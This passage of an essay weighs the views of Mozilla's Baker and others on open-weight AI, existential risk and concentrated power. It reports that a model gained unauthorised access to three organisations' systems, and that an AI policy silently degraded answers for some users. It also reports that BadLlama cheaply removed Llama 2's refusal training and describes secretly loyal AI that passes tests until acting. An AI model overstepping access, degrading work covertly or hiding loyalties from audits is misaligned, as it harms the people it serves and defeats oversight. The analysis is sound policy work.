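They also wrote that federal investigators had found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of leading American models and copy their abilities. This ought to worry Baker's side, because if much of the progress in open models comes from copying closed ones, that progress doesn't show that open developers could manage without the companies they are supposed to replace.

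The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work. The chairmen want open models to win, but only if they are American. This is close to the position in Schmidt's article that puzzled Baker.

Her own standard is harder to satisfy than theirs. Qwen and DeepSeek are the great successes of open-weight AI, but outsiders can't reproduce either. Widely adopted models give people something to run and adapt, which partly addresses her concern about who owns the tools people think with. They have done much less to increase the number of organisations that can build such tools.

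### What Mozilla's leaders propose now

Mozilla's current leaders have continued the argument without Baker, and their answers sometimes differ from hers. In *Owners, not renters*, Mozilla admitted that closed AI was winning because it was easier to use. A developer can get a prototype working in minutes with one company's service, while the open equivalents are spread across dozens of projects that don't work well together.

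Mozilla therefore made practical plans for 2026. Its company Mozilla.ai would join the scattered parts into a set of tools called any-suite, and the Mozilla Data Collective would run a marketplace for properly licensed data. In its strategy, Mozilla calls computing power "the choke point", as Widder, West and Whittaker would, but only sketches remedies, such as putting idle chips to use.

Mozilla's leaders wrote that openness wins "when it becomes the better deal", not by being more principled. In her post on the ethos of open source, Baker emphasized instead that the movement was about more than convenience and saving money. But she was just as realistic about customers. When asked at FOSDEM how to get ordinary people to choose more ethical products, she answered that the market is "brutal" and that you can't educate everyone, because most people are busy paying their bills and trying to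 keep their children from being bullied.

Mozilla also rents AI from other companies. In CXOTalk's interview *Mozilla CTO*, Krikorian said an engineer at a Mozilla subsidiary had used $10,000 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in one month on a $200 subscription. He noted that the price could change at any moment.

In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026), Surman presented a framework for describing how open an AI system is. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts that Mozilla held with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Surman and his co-authors treat openness as a matter of degree and look separately at a system's data, code, weights and documentation. They deliberately don't recommend one correct level of openness for every system.

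The framework describes Llama, DeepSeek and OLMo better than a simple yes or no on whether they are open. But it does not provide a single definition like the one Baker thought had let open source developers present a united position. A law that gives open source AI special treatment has to specify which systems qualify, and the framework leaves that decision to lawmakers.

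## Concentrated power and the risk of human extinction

Many AI researchers worry less about who owns the technology than about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a virus that starts a pandemic. Or developers might build systems more capable than any human that pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody can stop.

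Anyone with this fear could reasonably find Baker's programme alarming, because she wants powerful AI in more hands.

### The arguments of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two weeks earlier Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that only companies like theirs could afford to follow.

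The British government held its AI Safety Summit in November, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman and a co-author complained that the publicity around both events had offered only "unbridled optimism, or existential fear". They preferred competition, open source and regulation of present harms. They also warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open source AI. They didn't dismiss the long-term dangers, and praised Biden's order for looking into them. Baker doesn't draw their contrast with "existential fear" in any of her known statements.

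### What Baker has said about the danger

The Joint Statement that Baker signed came out at about the time of the summit. Its signatories, in the text Mozilla published, called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight, proprietary control of the most important models is the only protection from "society-scale harm". Because they were objecting to the idea that such control is the only remedy, somebody who thinks extinction quite likely could still sign. The signatories also admitted that malicious people can abuse open models.

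The only evidence on whether Baker thinks AI could end humanity is the unreliable machine summary of her Geneva conversation that December. Besides the entry on existential threat, Digital Watch attributes to her the view that stopping AI development might drive it underground. It also reports that she compared AI with the steam engine and the power loom, because people couldn't tell from their arrival what the Industrial Revolution would be like. According to another passage, Mozilla wanted research into understanding and controlling AI to happen soon, because waiting had gone badly with social media.

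All this would be consistent with Baker taking the danger seriously. But the same summary also attributes the fear of an existential threat to Kumar, the moderator, and the entry under Baker's name has no supporting facts, though most other entries do.

Baker apparently said that nobody yet knows how to make AI observable, so that people can see what a system is doing and why. She called this a computer science problem that needs time, money and computing power, and said the industry had not concentrated on it in the previous 18 months. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction want much the same research, because they can't tell a model's goals by looking at its weights.

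At FOSDEM, Baker did not mention extinction. She called AI "fascinating and exciting and terrifying", and told those in the audience who wanted to stand against it that they would not stop it. She gave little argument for this forecast beyond saying that the technology is powerful and new. People who want a halt can reply that a few companies make or rent out most of the necessary computers, so governments would know whom to regulate. For them, the concentration Baker complains about is an advantage because it makes a halt easier to enforce.

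Baker disputes one way of dealing with the danger of human extinction. In the statements found so far, she has not denied the danger or said how likely she thinks it is. It would therefore be wrong to quote her as saying that extinction is a distraction from the real problem of power.

### Why openness might make AI safer

The Joint Statement argued that outside scrutiny makes a technology safer, because independent researchers find problems that its developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose. It said that people abuse closed technology too, so keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe. It also said that hasty regulation can concentrate power and damage competition. It concluded that openness is "an antidote, not a poison".

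Baker's own argument against closed AI draws on her experience with browsers. She told the FOSDEM audience that in the early years she had answered "a million questions" about whether open software was less secure. She replied that people who use closed products don't know how insecure those products are. Mozilla had a fair idea of how insecure closed browsers were, because it shipped a browser itself and browsers tend to have similar holes. In her annual report essay, Baker wrote that closed systems had not been better for people's safety online, and that closed AI was "less trustworthy with greater consequences".

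She is right that secrecy is a poor defence, but publishing code doesn't mean that anybody will check it properly. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian gave two examples to Hendrix (2026), in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness*. Only two people maintained OpenSSL, open source security software used all over the internet, when the Heartbleed flaw was found in it. The other example is Firefox, where Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, found a whole series of them in code that anyone could have read for decades.

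A dangerous ability in an AI model also differs from a security hole in a browser. Browser developers want to fix security holes, so it helps them when a stranger finds one. But a model that can help somebody design a virus may be working properly. Outsiders who study its weights may discover the ability, but by then everybody else has the weights too.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, most copies of the browser soon update themselves. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot change or delete the copies people have already downloaded. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July open letter in favour of such models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

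Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues did so to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats both problems as real. It adds that people can run open-weight models where nobody is monitoring them, but also recognises that these models benefit researchers and people with little money.

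Defenders of open weights reply that the danger has to be compared with what people could do without the model. A model that repeats what is already in a library doesn't add much risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made it properly. The test is fair, but models have to keep passing it as they improve. It can also mislead if every developer compares its new model with the last open one, because each release may look harmless while the total danger grows a lot.

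In 2023 Amodei told Congress that advanced open source AI was on a "very dangerous path", partly because nobody can withdraw access to published weights. Krikorian replies that a company can cut off only its own customers, and he thinks the people Amodei fears were never going to be customers. Most of the laboratories that publish the strongest open-weight models are outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

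He is right that an American ban would leave the Chinese models available. But people with bad intentions do sign up as customers, as with the fraudulent accounts that the House chairmen complained about. A company can close such an account once it notices, but it can't revoke a download. And the existence of two million models doesn't make it safe to publish one that is more dangerous than any of them.

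These arguments are mostly about people misusing AI, but a model that acts on its own is a problem for closed developers too. Artifacts' *Open it up* mentions Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. Keeping the weights private had not prevented this, but it meant Anthropic could still withdraw or retrain the model everywhere, which would have been impossible if thousands of people had copies.

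### Who should have Mythos?

The Mythos affair is a hard case for both sides. Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous for general release. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), the company had sent a preview to about 150 organisations since April. Mozilla's Firefox team was one of them. In June Anthropic kept Mythos itself restricted but released Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described as a public version with some safeguards.

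*'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported that a US government order then led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, and that the government was facing a lawsuit over its restriction of foreign access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. By 27 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, but *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Fable 5 was still restricted. Anthropic has since released later versions of Fable to the public.

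If Anthropic had published the weights in April instead, Mozilla could have used the model to find holes in Firefox, but criminals could have found the same holes on the same day. The criminals would have had the easier job, because an attacker needs only one hole that works, while defenders have to write a repair, test it and get it onto millions of machines. The limited preview gave defenders a head start. This is a strong argument for restriction, and Baker has not answered it in anything she has said about open alternatives.

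But a private company chose the 150 organisations, and after June a government minister also had a say. This is the concentration of power that Baker fears. Mozilla was on the list, so it could repair its browser early. Krikorian asked about people like the maintainer of cURL, a small program for fetching web pages. Such a person may maintain software that half the world uses and still not be anyone's partner. ENISA, which protects Europeans from cyberattacks, found that it could lose the tool because of a decision in Washington.

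Krikorian told Hendrix that he wanted to speed up access "to the right people under the right measures", but he didn't ask Anthropic to publish the model. Anthropic had pledged about $4 million to help open source communities use such tools, and he wanted every company that relies on open source to contribute something. So even Mozilla's technology chief accepts that some people should have Mythos before others, though he disagrees about how many.

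He could also have asked who writes the list. It would probably be better for a public body to draw it up by published rules, put the maintainers of widely used software near the top, and widen access as they finish their repairs. Foreign governments would have to trust that body, which would be difficult after June. The head start won't last anyway, because other developers will build models with similar abilities, and some of them may publish the weights.

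### The letters of July

The argument became public a month after the Mythos order. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) described the July letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open models while the White House considered how to respond to advanced Chinese ones. More than 270 organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, including Mozilla, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

The signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. That is true, but it doesn't mean both should get a new model at the same moment. Their better argument is that a few closed models become "single points of failure". In June, a single order had just taken two of the most capable models away from everyone who used them. A hospital or bank that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

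Anthropic didn't sign, but three days later it published a reply, which Willison (2026) summarised in *Open letters about AI development*. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American companies do, and that people might use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training one model on another's output, but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The two sides are therefore closer than the public quarrel suggests, at least in their published statements, since neither asked for a ban and both accepted that open weights carry risks.

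The next day another letter appeared, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei. Willison reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worried that AI systems were speeding up AI research while companies raced one another. This is a more serious challenge to Baker than the quarrel over open weights, because she thinks nobody can stop the technology, and many of the people building it were asking for the means to slow it down. Those means don't exist yet, so the letter doesn't show that she is wrong.

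On 29 July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined in with an article proposing "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The phrase seems close to Baker's own position, though Battelle (2026) quoted it with some scepticism in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*. Scott (2026) complains in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two industry letters which seem to contradict each other point towards the same future.

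### When concentrated power is the catastrophe

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, rejects the framing used so far, in which concentrated power is something people might accept in exchange for safety. He agrees that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he thinks the safety debate has focused too much on keeping AI away from bad actors and too little on who ends up with the power.

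Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. It bothered Konwinski that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. He wants public and philanthropic money for a shared research centre near the frontier of AI, and argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly point out mistakes. He admits that the centre's budget would never match those of the largest companies.

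Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much worse outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country by force has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. Once AI systems can do those jobs, a small group might not need anyone else's consent.

Davidson and his colleagues think a head of state or a company executive could replace people with AI systems that are personally loyal to that leader. They think someone could also train secret loyalties into a system, which would pass its tests and work normally until it was time to act on them. If one group had exclusive use of the best AI for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks, they argue, nobody else could resist it. They recommend rules against such uses, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing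 the most powerful abilities among several institutions that can check one another.

A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have lost control of its future. People who fear existential risk therefore have their own reason to share Baker's worry about concentrated power. This risk also makes her idea of an external brain more troubling, because a company that secretly controlled the loyalties of everyone's personal AI would have more influence than any newspaper owner ever had.

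The case for her remedy is more mixed. Hidden loyalties are a good reason to let outsiders inspect a model's training data and code as well as its weights, which is what she meant by reproducibility. But Davidson and his colleagues want to share dangerous abilities among institutions that can restrain each other, and a government could do that without publishing the weights. Publishing them might not prevent a coup anyway, because the plotters could download them too, and whoever had the most chips could run the most copies.
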